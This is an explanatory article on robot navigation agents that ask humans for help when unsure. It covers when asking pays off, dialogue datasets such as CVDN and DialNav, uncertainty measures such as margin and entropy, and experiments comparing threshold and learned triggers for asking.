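# Navigation agents that ask humans for help when they are unsure

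## What it means for a navigating agent to ask for help

A navigating agent is a real or simulated robot that has to reach a place or an object in a building using what its own camera shows. Most research on such agents is called vision-and-language navigation. In this research, a person states the goal in ordinary words, and the agent has to turn those words into movement, usually in a house it has never entered and without a map. Some of these agents can also stop and ask someone who knows more about the route, the object, or what the person meant.

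The *navigator* is the agent that moves and may ask for help. The *helper* answers it, and can be a person or a program with access to the map (papers often call it an oracle). *Vision-and-Language Navigation* (Gu, Stefani et al., 2022) sorts the field's tasks by how much the two may communicate. In many tasks, the navigator gets one instruction at the start and nothing afterwards. In others, it can only signal that it needs help, and the helper replies with something like "go left". In the tasks that allow the most communication, the navigator can ask questions in its own words.

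A robot that never asks for help will sometimes go to the wrong room, but answering its questions takes a person's time and attention. If it asks at every doorway, the person might almost as well walk there themselves. The main design problem is therefore deciding when the robot should ask.

### One episode, step by step

A robot in an unfamiliar flat might be given this request: "Go through the kitchen, cross the living room and stop in the bedroom on the left." An episode is everything from the request to the robot's decision to stop.

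*Embodied Agents Take Control* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses a nearly minimal set-up. The navigator sees one forward-facing colour image and has four commands: move forward 25 centimetres, turn left 15 degrees, turn right 15 degrees, and stop. It has no map, depth reading or collision signal. It picks a few commands, the simulator runs them, and it looks again.

*Ask to Evolve* (Sheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) treats asking for help as an action, like moving or stopping. Its navigator runs on a general-purpose multimodal model (one that takes in both images and text). At each decision, the model chooses one tool, with no separate rule for when to ask. It can move somewhere, inspect something, consult its memory, send a question in its own words, or stop.

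Back in the flat, the navigator goes through the kitchen into the living room and finds two open doors on the left. It could pick one and walk through, or turn for a better view. Suppose it instead asks the helper, "Which of the two doors on the left do you mean?" The helper replies, "The one past the bookcase."

After receiving an answer, the navigator still has to find the bookcase it mentions in the image, choose the door, get through without jamming in the frame, look around, and judge that it has arrived. Then it issues the stop command, which permanently ends the episode. If the navigator can't pick out the bookcase, even a correct answer won't help it.

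Some requests for help are for an action rather than information. The physical robot that Sheng and colleagues tested can ask a person to open a closed door, which changes the building but gives the robot no new information about the route.

### What the navigator has to find

The request in the flat described a route. With a request like this, the navigator has to match each phrase to the scene in order, and a useful question is usually about the next part of the route.

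In object-goal navigation, the agent is given no route, only a category of object to find, such as a refrigerator, and any refrigerator will do. *On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents* (Anderson, Chang, et al., 2018) notes that this task relies on prior knowledge of what a refrigerator looks like and where people keep one. Asking a question can shorten the search, but the agent doesn't need to ask which refrigerator to find.

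In instance-goal navigation, the target is one particular object, such as the user's own mug, and any other mug in the house is a wrong answer. Sheng and colleagues use two such benchmarks, in which the navigator receives only the object's category while the helper knows the exact object. A navigator that finds a chair cannot tell from the picture whether it is the right one, so it has to ask or guess.

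Simulators also differ in how the navigator moves. *A Comprehensive Survey and Systematic Real-World Evaluation of Embodied Vision-and-Language Navigation* (Wang, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) describes two arrangements. In the older one, the building is a graph of fixed viewpoints, and the navigator jumps between neighbouring viewpoints. In the newer one, the navigator moves through continuous space, either by small steps and turns or by heading for a nearby waypoint, and can collide with things.

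The usual measure of how often a navigator asks for help is the ask rate, the share of steps at which it asks. This rate depends on the length of a step, which matters when comparing navigators. Suppose a navigator asks one question on a ten-metre walk. The question is one decision in six if the viewpoints are two metres apart, but one in 41 if the navigator advances 25 centimetres at a time, before counting any turns.

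### Counting a success

The standard measures come from Anderson and colleagues, a working group that set out to make navigation results comparable. They insisted that the agent declare when it has finished and be judged by where it is when it does. Some earlier evaluations ended the episode as soon as the agent came near the goal, which gives credit to an agent that passes the goal by chance. They also wanted distance measured along a walkable path, since a robot separated from a mug by a wall may still have far to travel to reach it.

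*Success rate* is the share of episodes in which the navigator stops within a set distance of the goal. For route following, the usual distance is three metres. For object search, the distance varies a lot, and the choice can outweigh every other factor. Zhou and colleagues had a volunteer search for objects in 100 episodes through the same interface as their models. The volunteer succeeded in 43 episodes with a tolerance of 10 centimetres around the marked viewpoints, and in 85 with a tolerance of one metre.

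Success rate ignores wandering, so Anderson and colleagues proposed *success weighted by path length*, or SPL:

SPL = (1/N) · Σ Sᵢ · ℓᵢ / max(pᵢ, ℓᵢ)

Here N is the number of episodes, Sᵢ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, ℓᵢ is the length of the shortest path to the goal, and pᵢ is the length of the path the navigator took. A navigator that succeeds half the time, always by the shortest path, scores 0.5. One that always succeeds but travels twice as far as necessary also scores 0.5, though most people would much prefer it to the first. One that succeeds half the time and travels twice as far as necessary scores 0.25.

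*ObjectNav Revisited* (2020) lists several weaknesses of SPL (success weighted by path length), including that it counts only distance travelled and so doesn't penalize turning on the spot. It doesn't penalize questions either. An agent that asks for help at every doorway and then takes the shortest path scores a perfect 1.0, which is why some later work uses a weighted success rate that reduces the credit for success by a penalty for the questions asked.

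The best general-purpose models of 2026 follow most routes in simulation without help. In one run by Zhou and colleagues, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded in 82 of 100 episodes, while a human tester succeeded in 94. In most of its 18 failures, the model never came within three metres of the goal. Physical robots succeed much less often. Wang and colleagues measured one method at 61% success in simulation and 22% on a real robot, where a second method reached 51%.

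The model in that 82-in-100 run was told that "nobody can answer questions". Sheng and colleagues used the same 100 routes but allowed questions. Their navigator, running on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with a richer set of sensors and tools, succeeded in 86 episodes without asking and in all 100 with asking. SPL rose from 63.7% to 82.2%. Dividing SPL by success rate gives the average efficiency of a successful episode, which rose from about 0.74 to 0.82, so the answers made routes more direct as well as preventing failures.

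That is a large effect, but the helper was nearly ideal. It was a second model that had access to the navigator's position, the target and the shortest path, and it could answer up to ten questions per task. The result shows how much a strong navigator gains from near-perfect directions, and it would gain less from a person who only half remembers the layout.

### Three sources of uncertainty

A navigator can be unsure for quite different reasons, and the right response depends on which one it is.

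With *ambiguity*, the uncertainty lies in the request. If someone says "go to my mug" and there are three mugs on the shelf, even a navigator with perfect eyesight and a full floor plan would have to guess, because only the speaker knows which mug is meant. Gu and colleagues give the example of a robot sent for fruit that asks whether the person wants the banana in the refrigerator or the apple on the table. The answer tells the robot both what to get and where to go.

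With *ignorance*, the request is clear but the navigator doesn't know enough to carry it out. Someone says "stop at the washing machine" and the flat has exactly one, but the navigator faces two closed doors and can't tell which leads to the laundry, or it mistakes the dishwasher for a washing machine. Anyone who knows the flat could help. The navigator could also open a door and look, though looking wouldn't help in the case of the three mugs.

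Some requests are impossible to carry out as stated, such as a request for the plate on the kitchen table when the plate is in the lounge. Su, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *VLN-NF*, cite a study of memory in which people misplaced an object about once in every seven attempts at recall, so household robots should encounter such requests routinely. They built a test by replacing the target in existing instructions with a plausible object that the named room does not contain. The navigator may end the episode by declaring the target not found.

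A navigator can't tell from one glance that an object is missing, so it has to search the room first. Su and colleagues warn that just adding a "not found" option to a trained navigator can make it give up too early. Searching also changes when a question is useful. If the agent asks "are you sure it's in the kitchen?" at the start, a person who is mistaken will sincerely say yes. After a search, the agent can say "there is no plate in the kitchen, where else could it be?", which gives the person new information to consider.

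A navigator may be unable to tell an ambiguous request from one it could resolve by looking around. In the example of the two doors on the left of the living room, the request was ambiguous if both doors lead to bedrooms, but if one leads to a study, the request was clear and the navigator hadn't looked.

### The value of asking

The rule for deciding is short: ask when the expected gain from the answer exceeds the cost of asking. Write *p*(act) for the chance of success if the navigator acts now, *p*(ask) for its chance of success after an answer, averaged over the answers it might get, and *c* for the cost of the question. Then ask if

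*p*(ask) − *p*(act) > *c*

The penalty for each question has to be in the same unit as success. A penalty of 0.1 means that ten questions bother the user as much as one failed errand.

Suppose two mugs are equally likely to be the right one, the navigator reaches whichever mug it heads for 80% of the time, and asking a question carries a penalty of 0.1. If it guesses, it succeeds with probability 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. If it asks which mug, it succeeds with probability 0.8. The navigator should ask, because the gain of 0.4 exceeds the penalty by 0.3.

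Now suppose a navigator is in a corridor with five doors that look identical, each equally likely to be the right one. If it guesses, its chance of success is 0.20. The helper can only say that the right door has a brass handle, and the camera barely resolves the handles, so the answer raises that chance to just 0.22. The penalty for asking is still 0.1, which exceeds the 0.02 gain by 0.08, so the navigator should not ask.

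The navigator in the corridor is less certain than the one with the mugs, because it has five plausible options instead of two. A rule of asking whenever unsure would therefore put the corridor question first, even though the question about the mugs would help more. A lot of confusion about when agents should ask comes from treating uncertainty as a measure of how much an agent would gain from asking.

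Decision theorists call the gain from asking the value of information. *Enter the Mind Palace* (2025), a paper on robots that explore buildings to answer questions, defines it as the expected reduction in cost from learning something, and notes that it is zero when the new fact would not change the best action. For example, if the navigator would take the left-hand door whatever the helper said, asking has no value, even if the navigator is unsure about that door.

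Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, turn the rule into a working procedure for language-model assistants. Their program lists several guesses at what the user wants and weights each by how well it fits the conversation. It simulates the user's answer under each guess, picks the best action given that answer, and averages the resulting scores. It then subtracts a penalty for the question and the reply, and asks only if the result is higher than the value of acting at once.

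They contrast this with the common practice of asking until uncertainty falls below a threshold, which ignores whether the answer improves the outcome. On a benchmark of household tasks with unstated user preferences, their program satisfied 56 to 59% of the preferences. A model trained specifically to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many. An assistant that always asked also did worse than the program, by around 6 points. Part of that margin may come from the program scoring several candidate actions before choosing one. The benchmark also tested household planning, not navigation. Still, the results are decent evidence that asking more questions does not necessarily help an assistant serve its user better.

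In a separate question-answering task from the same experiments, asking often added nothing when the user could easily correct the assistant afterwards. For a navigation agent, how easy a mistake is to correct depends on how far it takes the agent from its target. Going to the wrong floor is harder to correct than going to the wrong mug on the right shelf.

*Multimodal Embodied Agents* (2026) frames the decision as a choice among acting, gathering more information, and asking, and adds that it matters whether the agent can undo the action. Asking should therefore be compared with the best alternative. Suppose the user had asked for the green mug, and turning around for a better look would raise the chance of success from 0.4 to 0.75, with a penalty of 0.01. The net value of looking is 0.74, while the net value of asking is 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7. Asking is still clearly better than acting immediately,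 but it is no longer the best choice.

Some systems use hand-written approximations. *Ask When It Pays* (2026), which deals with finding particular objects, instructs its planner to ask when it cannot decide at an ambiguous branch, to move when one option is clearly best, and never to ask for something it has already learned. These rules are sensible, but they leave out the numbers, which are the hard part. A navigator has to estimate its chance of success both without an answer and with one it hasn't heard yet. If it is confidently wrong about which door is the bedroom, it will estimate the value of asking at roughly zero, even though a question would have prevented the mistake.

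## Setting up the dialogue: what the guide knows and what it may say

The value of a question depends on the answer, so the designer of a navigator that asks for help must first decide what the helper knows and how much of it the helper may share. A helper that can see the shortest path to the goal can reply usefully to almost any message, even the single word "help", but one that has only a floor plan must work out where the navigator is before it can give directions, so the wording of the question matters.

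### Two people and a hidden route

Much of the research on dialogue in navigation goes back to the Cooperative Vision-and-Dialog Navigation (CVDN) dataset, described in *Vision-and-Dialog Navigation* (Thomason, Murray and colleagues, 2019). To collect it, the researchers paired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs. One worker, the navigator, steered through a photographed house, and the other was the helper, or guide.

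Both workers saw the same hint, such as "The goal room contains a plant". The team picked objects that appear two to four times in a house, so the hint alone never identified the room, and they started the navigator far from all the candidate rooms. The navigator could move, type a question, or guess that the current room was the goal. A wrong guess froze the controls until the navigator asked a question.

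The helper watched the navigator's view throughout. When the navigator asked a question, the helper could play an animation of the next five steps along the shortest path to the right room before typing a reply. The team chose five steps because people had managed to describe routes of about six steps in an earlier dataset.

The result was 2,050 dialogues in 83 houses, for a little over $7,000. A typical dialogue has about three exchanges. The helper's five-step limit probably explains much of that average, because the shortest route was 17.4 steps long on average and a helper who sees five steps at a time needs three or four turns to cover it. In around 5% of the dialogues, the navigator found the room by luck without asking anything.

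The helper's full view also made careful questions unnecessary. Thomason and colleagues read 100 of the dialogues and classified 22.7% of the navigators' messages as vacuous, compared with 2.3% of the helpers'. They give the example "Ok, now where?", which this helper could answer as well as any detailed question.

### Progress in metres

Thomason and colleagues then built a task for programs, Navigation from Dialog History. They cut each dialogue at every exchange, which gave 7,415 problems. In each one, the program receives the name of the target object and the conversation so far, starts where the human navigator was standing, and must move towards the goal room.

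One answer usually covers only part of the route, so the team measured *goal progress* instead of success:

goal progress = d(start, goal) − d(end, goal)

Here d is the walking distance in metres to the nearest point of the goal room. A program that starts 20 metres away and stops 14 metres away scores 6, and one that stops farther away than it started gets a negative score.

In the first results, a program given the whole dialogue progressed only 2.35 metres in unfamiliar test houses, compared with 0.83 metres for one that moved at random. A program given just the name of the object progressed 1.90 metres, so the conversation added 0.45 metres.

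Scores have risen a lot since then. *Ask When It Pays* lists 5.58 metres for the 2021 system HAMT, 7.90 for the language-model navigator NaviLLM, and 8.50 for its own navigator, TANDEM. In October 2026, *Robust Vision-Language Navigation with Awareness of Instruction-Execution Progress* reported 6.90 with a model less than a tenth the size of NaviLLM. The best programs now roughly match human performance, which Thomason and colleagues put at roughly 8.48 metres, based on where their human navigators ended up after each answer.

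Goal progress can rise, though, while a navigator succeeds less often, as Shrivastava, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues (2021) found in *VISITRON*. When they added long routes to their navigator's training, its goal progress in unfamiliar houses rose from 2.71 to 3.25 metres, but its success rate fell from 33% to 27% and its SPL (success weighted by path length) from 25% to 11%. They think the long routes taught it to keep walking. They counted a run as a success if the navigator stopped near the end of the stretch the helper had described, so one that walked past that point could gain progress and still fail.

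### Why a recorded dialogue requires no questions

A program can score well on this task without ever asking a question, because the score doesn't depend on any decision to ask. The conversation is over before the program moves, and its questions came from a human navigator who asked them when unsure.

The recording can't simply continue either, because if the program leaves the human's route, the next recorded answer gives directions from a place where the program isn't. Shrivastava and colleagues rightly object that the task treats a dialogue as a fixed instruction. A high score shows that a program can follow directions given as a chat. Any navigator that asks for help will need that skill, but the task doesn't cover deciding when to ask or what to say.

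### Making the navigator speak

In *RMM* (Recursive Mental Model), Roman, Bisk and colleagues (2020) built two programs that talk to each other. The navigator moves and asks questions, and the guide sees images of the next five steps on the shortest path and answers in words. Before asking a question, the navigator drafts several, simulates a reply to each, and simulates the five moves it would make after each reply.

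During training, the system can check which of these imagined conversations brings the navigator closest to the goal. After training, it can't measure that distance, so it picks the conversation whose moves the navigator rates as most probable. This is unreliable because the navigator can give wrong moves a high probability, and the system will then pick the question that leads to them. The value-of-information program of Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also simulates answers, but it uses them to decide whether to ask. RMM instead asks after every fourth step, because the people in CVDN averaged 4.5 steps between questions.

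In unfamiliar houses, the full version progressed 5.6 metres out of a possible 29.3, and a plain version without the simulated conversations progressed 4.6. Both got further when Roman and colleagues gave them only the name of the object and no dialogue, progressing 7.3 and 6.8 metres respectively. The team suspects that the navigators had learned some other strategy, perhaps a way of searching houses, rather than how to use dialogue.

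Some of the conversations in the transcripts were poor. One navigator, trained on extra machine-written dialogue, asked "should i go into the room?" and the guide replied "you are in the goal room" when most of the route was still ahead. Human pairs always reached the goal, usually with three or four questions. RMM kept making progress for ten to fifteen questions but still covered less than a quarter of the distance.

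Shrivastava and colleagues built VISITRON, a navigator that learns when to ask for help instead of asking on a fixed schedule. They labelled each step in the human dialogues "asked" or "moved" and trained a small classifier to predict the label. They added the classifier to an already trained navigator and kept that navigator's weights frozen, so the addition can't make it move any worse.

In unfamiliar houses, the classifier reached a balanced accuracy of 61%, which is the average of the share of asking steps and the share of moving steps it labeled correctly. A program that never asks would score 50%, so the classifier had learned only a little about when people ask.

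The labels also record when a person asked, which may not be when this navigator would benefit from an answer, since a program gets lost in different places from a person. People asked some of the questions only because a wrong guess had frozen the controls. Shrivastava and colleagues also compared the trigger with recordings rather than running it in a live conversation, so their result doesn't show whether asking at those moments raises success.

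### A helper that can't see the navigator

In all the work so far, the helper knows where the navigator is. *Goal-oriented Vision-and-Dialog Navigation via Reinforcement Learning* (Cao, Lu and colleagues, 2022) uses a simulated helper that doesn't. The helper has a map of the house and starts by assuming the navigator could be in any region. When the navigator reports a sofa, the helper rules out every region without one, and a report of a bookshelf then narrows the list further. Once exactly one region remains, the helper plans a route from there and passes on the first few moves. If several remain when the conversation ends, it gives no directions.

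The navigator learned by trial and error both when to start a conversation and which objects to mention. It succeeded more often than versions with scripted dialogue or no dialogue. It also held fewer successful conversations later in training, when it could navigate more of the house without help. A navigator should behave this way as it learns, but the evidence is narrow because Cao and colleagues trained and tested it in the same two houses, and the conversations consisted of coded messages rather than sentences.

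Han, Min and colleagues (2025), in *DialNav*, tried the same idea with real language and many more houses. They first recorded 2,231 episodes of people doing the task, in a dataset called RAIN (Remote Assistance in Navigation). The helper had a floor plan, a list of rooms with their contents, and a way to look around the house, but could not see the navigator. After reading a question, the helper guessed the navigator's location, and the software drew the shortest path from there to the goal.

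Under these conditions, 97% of first questions in a sample of 100 episodes described the surroundings. Questions averaged 28 words, whereas CVDN navigators wrote about 11 words per exchange. Episodes averaged 1.87 exchanges, compared with about three in CVDN, although the shortest routes were equally long. Locating the navigator takes effort, so helpers tended to give as much of the route as they could at once.

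In 15% of first exchanges, helpers also asked the navigator questions. One navigator reported a living room with a greyish blue fireplace and a mirror above it. The helper replied that several rooms had such a fireplace and asked for more detail. The navigator added a long white couch with five small white chairs beside it, and the helper found the room.

Han and colleagues then replaced both people with programs. At each step, a trigger trained on the recordings determines whether the navigator asks for help. If it fires, a second model writes a question describing what the camera shows, such as a bathroom with a white bathtub. The helper compares that question with every point on the map and takes the best match as the navigator's position. Another model turns the images along the shortest path from that point into directions. The navigator treats the conversation as its new instruction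 and continues until the trigger fires again or the navigator stops.

The table shows the system's success rates without dialogue, with dialogue, and with dialogue plus a helper that received the navigator's true position.

| Set-up | Familiar houses | New houses (validation) | New houses (test) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No dialogue | 18.2% | 15.4% | 12.7% |
| Dialogue, helper estimates the position | 27.0% | 13.9% | 11.9% |
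| Dialogue, helper has the true position | 31.4% | 19.8% | 17.3% |

Asking for help improved navigation a good deal in familiar houses but slightly harmed it in new ones, unless the helper knew where the navigator was. On the validation houses, a helper who knew the navigator's position raised the score by 4.4 points compared with no help, and having to estimate that position lowered the score by 5.9 points.

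### When the helper has the wrong room

Suppose the navigator is in a bedroom on the third floor, but the helper thinks it is in a similar bedroom on the second. The helper says to leave by the door on the right and go down the stairs. Those directions are correct for the second-floor bedroom, but the navigator can probably follow them too, because its own room also has a door and there are stairs nearby. It therefore doesn't notice the mistake, ends up on the wrong floor, and describes a place off the correct route in its next question.

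This must have happened constantly in the live runs. The helper's estimate was off by 22 to 23 metres on average, in houses where the shortest route to the goal averaged 31 metres. Choosing a point at random gave an error of 19 to 22 metres on the recorded human questions, so the helper did no better than guessing. The same type of locating model was off by only 11 to 17 metres on questions written by people, which suggests that the programs' questions caused much of the error.

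A grammatical question can still describe several bedrooms in the same house. When Han and colleagues had a general-purpose image-and-text model write the questions, the fluency score rose from 4.7 to 9.0 out of 10, but the position error stayed about the same.

Dialogue helped even in familiar houses, which is a little odd because the position error was just as large there. One likely reason is that the helper also describes the goal room and tells the navigator where to stop. This information is correct even if the helper is wrong about where the navigator is, and a navigator that trained in the house may recognise the room from it.

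In new houses, bad directions seem to have reduced the wandering that sometimes led the navigator to the goal room. Without dialogue, it passed through the goal room in 33% of validation episodes, though it often failed to stop there. With dialogue, it took about a third fewer steps and passed through the goal room in only 21% of episodes.

Cao and colleagues' helper guards against some of this by staying silent until only one region is left. The DialNav program, by contrast, always picks a position and answers from it. Human helpers did better by asking for more detail, so a helper program also needs a way to decide when it is too unsure to answer.

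### What synthetic dialogues changed

The small amount of training data was one obvious possible cause. In *Advancing DialNav through Automatic Embodied Dialog Augmentation* (June 2026), Han, Jung and colleagues produced 238,000 artificial episodes from existing navigation datasets, each made by joining two to four recorded routes end to end. At each join, a model's description of the view became the navigator's question, and the human-written instruction for the next route became the answer. A language model then rewrote the pieces as a conversation, at a cost of about $400 for the whole set.

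A tenth of the episodes include a mistake added on purpose, so that the programs encounter conversations that go wrong. The helper misjudges the position, or the navigator takes a wrong turn or walks too far.

The extra data alone raised success in new houses only from 14.5%, for their version of the 2025 system, to 18.3%. The older training method cut each episode into separate pieces, so the navigator never practised with a conversation that grew as it moved. The new method takes the navigator along the whole recorded route, adding each exchange as it comes. At each exchange, it also lets a copy of the navigator choose its own route and trains that copy to head back towards the goal.

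This method had a success rate of 15.8% without the new data and 25.7% with it. A better locating model raised the rate to 29.1%. In familiar houses, the full system reached 58.2%, up from 30.8%. Practice at recovering from mistakes mattered only in new houses, where removing it cut success from 29.1% to 21.2%.

Locating the navigator is still difficult. On human-written questions from new houses, the better model had an average error of 11.5 metres and came within three metres about a third of the time.

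The number of questions also rose, from 5.6 to 11.1 per episode in new houses. Those episodes lasted about 21 steps, so the navigator asked roughly one question every two steps. People had asked fewer than two per episode. A human guide would probably have stopped answering, but DialNav's success rate doesn't penalize questions.

Han and colleagues tested the 2026 system with human partners. When the program helped a human navigator, success in new houses rose from 14.3% with the old system to 44.0%. When a human helped the program navigate, success rose only from 13.6% to 20.0%, which is lower than the 29.1% the two programs achieved together. The episodes may not be comparable, but the navigating program seems to have been weaker than the helping program, either because it described its position badly or because it couldn't follow what people told it.

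### Choosing what the helper knows

The 2026 system also attempted CVDN in live conversation, with a helper that was given the navigator's true position and described the next five steps. In new houses it progressed 15.7 metres out of 29.3, compared with 5.6 for RMM. The system therefore looks fairly strong when the helper has its position, even though it failed most DialNav episodes in new houses. However, the two scores measure different things.

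When the helper knows the shortest path, any navigator that can follow directions will score well, whatever it asks. Sheng and colleagues got 100 successes out of 100 with such a helper. *Ask When It Pays* points out that a navigator can raise its success rate just by repeatedly asking for the route. RMM's navigators also had a well-informed helper, but they did worse with dialogue than without it, apparently because they hadn't learned to use the answers.

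Designers have limited the helper in other ways. In VNLA and HANNA, two other tasks from 2019, the navigator only signals that it needs help and then gets directions. Some later helpers describe the target object instead of the route, and others set a penalty for each type of answer. These choices change what a question can achieve, so success rates from different set-ups are weak evidence of which navigator is better at asking.

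A helper that has to work out the situation does test communication, since a vague question now has consequences. But a failure could come from the question, the position estimate, the directions or the walking, and the success rate alone doesn't show which. Han and colleagues' third condition partly solves this. Running the same navigator with and without telling the helper its true position shows how much communication failures lower the success rate. More studies should make this comparison, since it needs no new data.

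The right helper also depends on where the robot will work. Someone in the same room can see the robot, so a test that hides its position would be needlessly hard. Someone answering a message from the office may know the house perfectly but not which bedroom the robot is in, and so be unable to answer a question like "Ok, now where?"

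## Reading uncertainty from the navigator

The navigator needs a trigger, a rule or learned policy that decides at each step whether to ask or act. It can't directly measure how much an answer would raise its chance of success, so most triggers use a substitute, usually some measure of how unsure the navigator is about its next move.

### One junction, three measures

At each step, a typical trained navigator scores every available move and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. Where a hallway splits three ways, for example, it might give the left door 0.5, the corridor ahead 0.3 and the right door 0.2.

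The simplest measure is the highest probability, here 0.5. The margin is the gap between the top two, 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2. Entropy uses all the probabilities:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Entropy is zero when one move has all the probability. With three moves, it peaks at about 1.58 bits when they are equally likely. At this junction it is

H = 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 1.74 + 0.2 × 2.32 ≈ 1.49 bits

The table compares this junction with two others.

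| Move probabilities | Highest probability | Margin | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 1.49 bits |
| 0.9, 0.06, 0.04 | 0.9 | 0.84 | 0.57 bits |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.00 bit |

By every measure, the navigator is less sure at the first junction than at the second. The third junction has the same highest probability as the first, but it looks more uncertain by margin and less uncertain by entropy. If the navigator will ask "this door or that one?", the margin is probably the better measure, because it compares exactly those two options.

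Entropy also grows with the number of available moves. An even split between two doors gives 1 bit, and one among eight gives 3 bits. A threshold that works in corridors will therefore trigger requests for help too often in a large hall, unless the designer divides the entropy by its maximum for that number of moves.

### How the measures mislead

Suppose the navigator comes to a kitchen island and gives each way around it a probability of 0.5. The margin is zero and the entropy is as high as it can be for two moves, so nearly any threshold will trigger a question. But both ways lead to the same door, so the answer can't change whether the navigator gets there.

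The opposite error, being confident but wrong, does more damage. Suppose a navigator told to stop in the bedroom sees the end of a bed through the first open door and gives that door a score of 0.9. The room is actually a study with a sofa bed, and the bedroom is one door further on. The margin is 0.84, so a threshold high enough to catch this mistake would also make the navigator ask for help at almost every other junction.

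These measures are only as reliable as the navigator's probabilities. A navigator is *calibrated* if the moves it rates at 0.9 are right 90% of the time. Training pushes a navigator to give high probability to the right moves in the houses it trains on, but a navigator that is calibrated in those houses may not be calibrated in a new one.

*ELBA* (2023) adds a check before asking. Its agent measures its confusion by either entropy or the size of the model's gradient (roughly, how much the current prediction would change the model's weights). If the confusion is above a threshold, the agent drafts possible questions with likely answers, and asks one only if having the answer would lower its confusion. In the earlier example with five identical doors and a brass handle that the camera can barely see, this agent would probably not ask. At the kitchen island it would still ask, because the answer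 "go left" would remove all of its uncertainty, even though it would not make the agent more likely to arrive. In front of the study, its confusion would be below the threshold, so it would not draft a question.

### A threshold against a learned decision

*Just Ask* (Chi et al., 2019), one of the first experiments on triggers, compared a margin threshold with a trigger that the navigator learned. The navigator followed routes by jumping between fixed viewpoints. Whenever it asked for help, a simulated helper gave it the next move on the shortest path.

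The first version asked whenever the margin fell below a set value. This needs no extra training, so it can be added to an existing navigator. The second version had "ask" as an additional action and learned by trial and error when to use it, paying a penalty for each question. It also earned a reward for staying close to the described route, and without that reward it asked at every step. These are some of the results in unfamiliar houses:

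| Trigger | Questions per episode | Ask rate | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 0 | 0% | 47.1% |
| Margin below 0.1 | 0.56 | 10.3% | 56.2% |
| Margin below 0.3 | 1.33 | 21.4% | 69.5% |
| Margin below 0.4 | 1.68 | 25.5% | 75.6% |
| Margin below 0.5 | 1.99 | 28.7% | 80.7% |
| Learned, penalty 0.4 | 0.85 | 13.9% | 59.8% |
| Learned, penalty 0.2 | 1.59 | 21.8% | 71.0% |
| Learned, penalty 0.1 | 1.92 | 25.9% | 73.2% |

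At about two questions per episode, the agent succeeded 80.7% of the time with the plain threshold and 73.2% with the learned trigger. Chi and colleagues conclude that the two perform about equally at the same ask rate. This is true, but the agent also walked further with the learned trigger, and extra moves lower the ask rate. The number of questions per episode is closer to what the user experiences.

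In the margin results, each additional question per episode raised success by about 17 points, whether the threshold rose from 0 to 0.1 or from 0.4 to 0.5. If help matters most when the margin is tiny, the first questions should have raised success more than the later ones. The later questions may have gained value because a route succeeds only if the navigator gets nearly every turn right. Or the margin may be a weak guide, and a perfect direction, with no penalty for asking, may help almost anywhere. The comparison doesn't include a navigator that asks at random at the same rate, which would have helped to settle this.

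The learned trigger handled wrong answers much better than the threshold did. Chi and colleagues made the helper sometimes give a wrong move, usually one close to the right direction. When 40% of answers were wrong, the threshold version still asked about two questions, and its success rate fell from 80.7% to 56.2%. The learned version asked 4.4 questions, up from 1.9, and succeeded 72.2% of the time. It overtakes the threshold version somewhere between 10% and 20% wrong answers, a rate that a person giving directions from memory could easily reach.

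### Instructions that leave something out

All the measures so far are based on the navigator's moves. Sometimes the problem is in the instruction, and then it may be better to examine the instruction itself.

Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *What Limits Vision-and-Language Navigation?*, examined 100 successful and 100 failed episodes by one navigator, StreamVLN. For each episode, they gave three general-purpose models the instruction and ten images from the intended route, and asked whether the directions could fit more than one path. On average, the models found such ambiguity in 22.7% of the successes and 48.3% of the failures. Ambiguity about where to stop was also more common in failures, by 17.7 percentage points.

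In this half-and-half sample, the navigator failed in about 68% of the episodes with ambiguous directions and 40% of the rest. Wang, Fang and colleagues write that ambiguity directly increases the likelihood of failure, but they found only a correlation. Long routes through buildings full of similar rooms are harder both to describe and to walk, which alone could produce the correlation. About half of the failures had directions that the models had labelled clear.

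A better test of cause is to keep the route the same and change the instruction. *To Ask or Not to Ask?* (Abraham, Garg and Dayoub, 2024) used a dataset in which each route has a detailed instruction and a shorter one that people wrote by deliberately leaving out details. One detailed instruction is to turn left at the doorway to the stairs, walk around the right side of the rail, and turn left into the room with the French doors. The shorter version is "Go into the room with the French doors", but the navigator comes across two such rooms.

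The short instructions lowered SPL from 54.5% to 47.4% for DUET, a navigator that maps the places it has seen, and from 43.8% to 31.6% for the older HAMT. Missing details therefore cause failures, at least for navigators trained on detailed instructions.

Abraham and colleagues then built a detector that uses the instruction as well as the path. At each step, it adds the navigator's proposed move to the places visited so far. An attention network, which learns how strongly each word relates to each place, combines this path with the instruction. A small classifier labels the move "certain" or "uncertain". An "uncertain" label triggers a request to a helper that supplies the best next move. The navigator's weights don't change.

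The detector needs examples of uncertain steps, and the team tried two ways of labelling them. Under the first, a step is uncertain if the navigator's proposed move is wrong. For the second, they divided the detailed instruction into pieces and matched each piece to a stretch of the route. A step is then uncertain if the piece for that stretch is missing from the instruction the navigator received. For the first kind of label, they also pretrained the attention network to pick out the words that explain each move.

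The detectors were tested in new houses on an even mix of short and detailed instructions. The table gives the results for DUET. Precision is the share of help requests made when the proposed move was wrong, and recall is the share of wrong moves that led to a request.

| Basis for asking | SPL | Precision | Recall | Episodes with a request (detailed / short) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold set by conformal prediction | 96.4% | 36% | 99% | 100% / 100% |
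| Navigator's own attention and move scores | 52.1% | 72% | 11% | 28% / 33% |
| Detector trained on entropy labels | 55.9% | 47% | 15% | 64% / 65% |
| Path and instruction, wrong-move labels, with practice | 58.1% | 63% | 18% | 40% / 46% |
| Path and instruction, missing-piece labels | 75.2% | 38% | 39% | 26% / 79% |

Conformal prediction, a statistical way of choosing a threshold, made the navigator ask at almost every step here, which SPL doesn't penalize.

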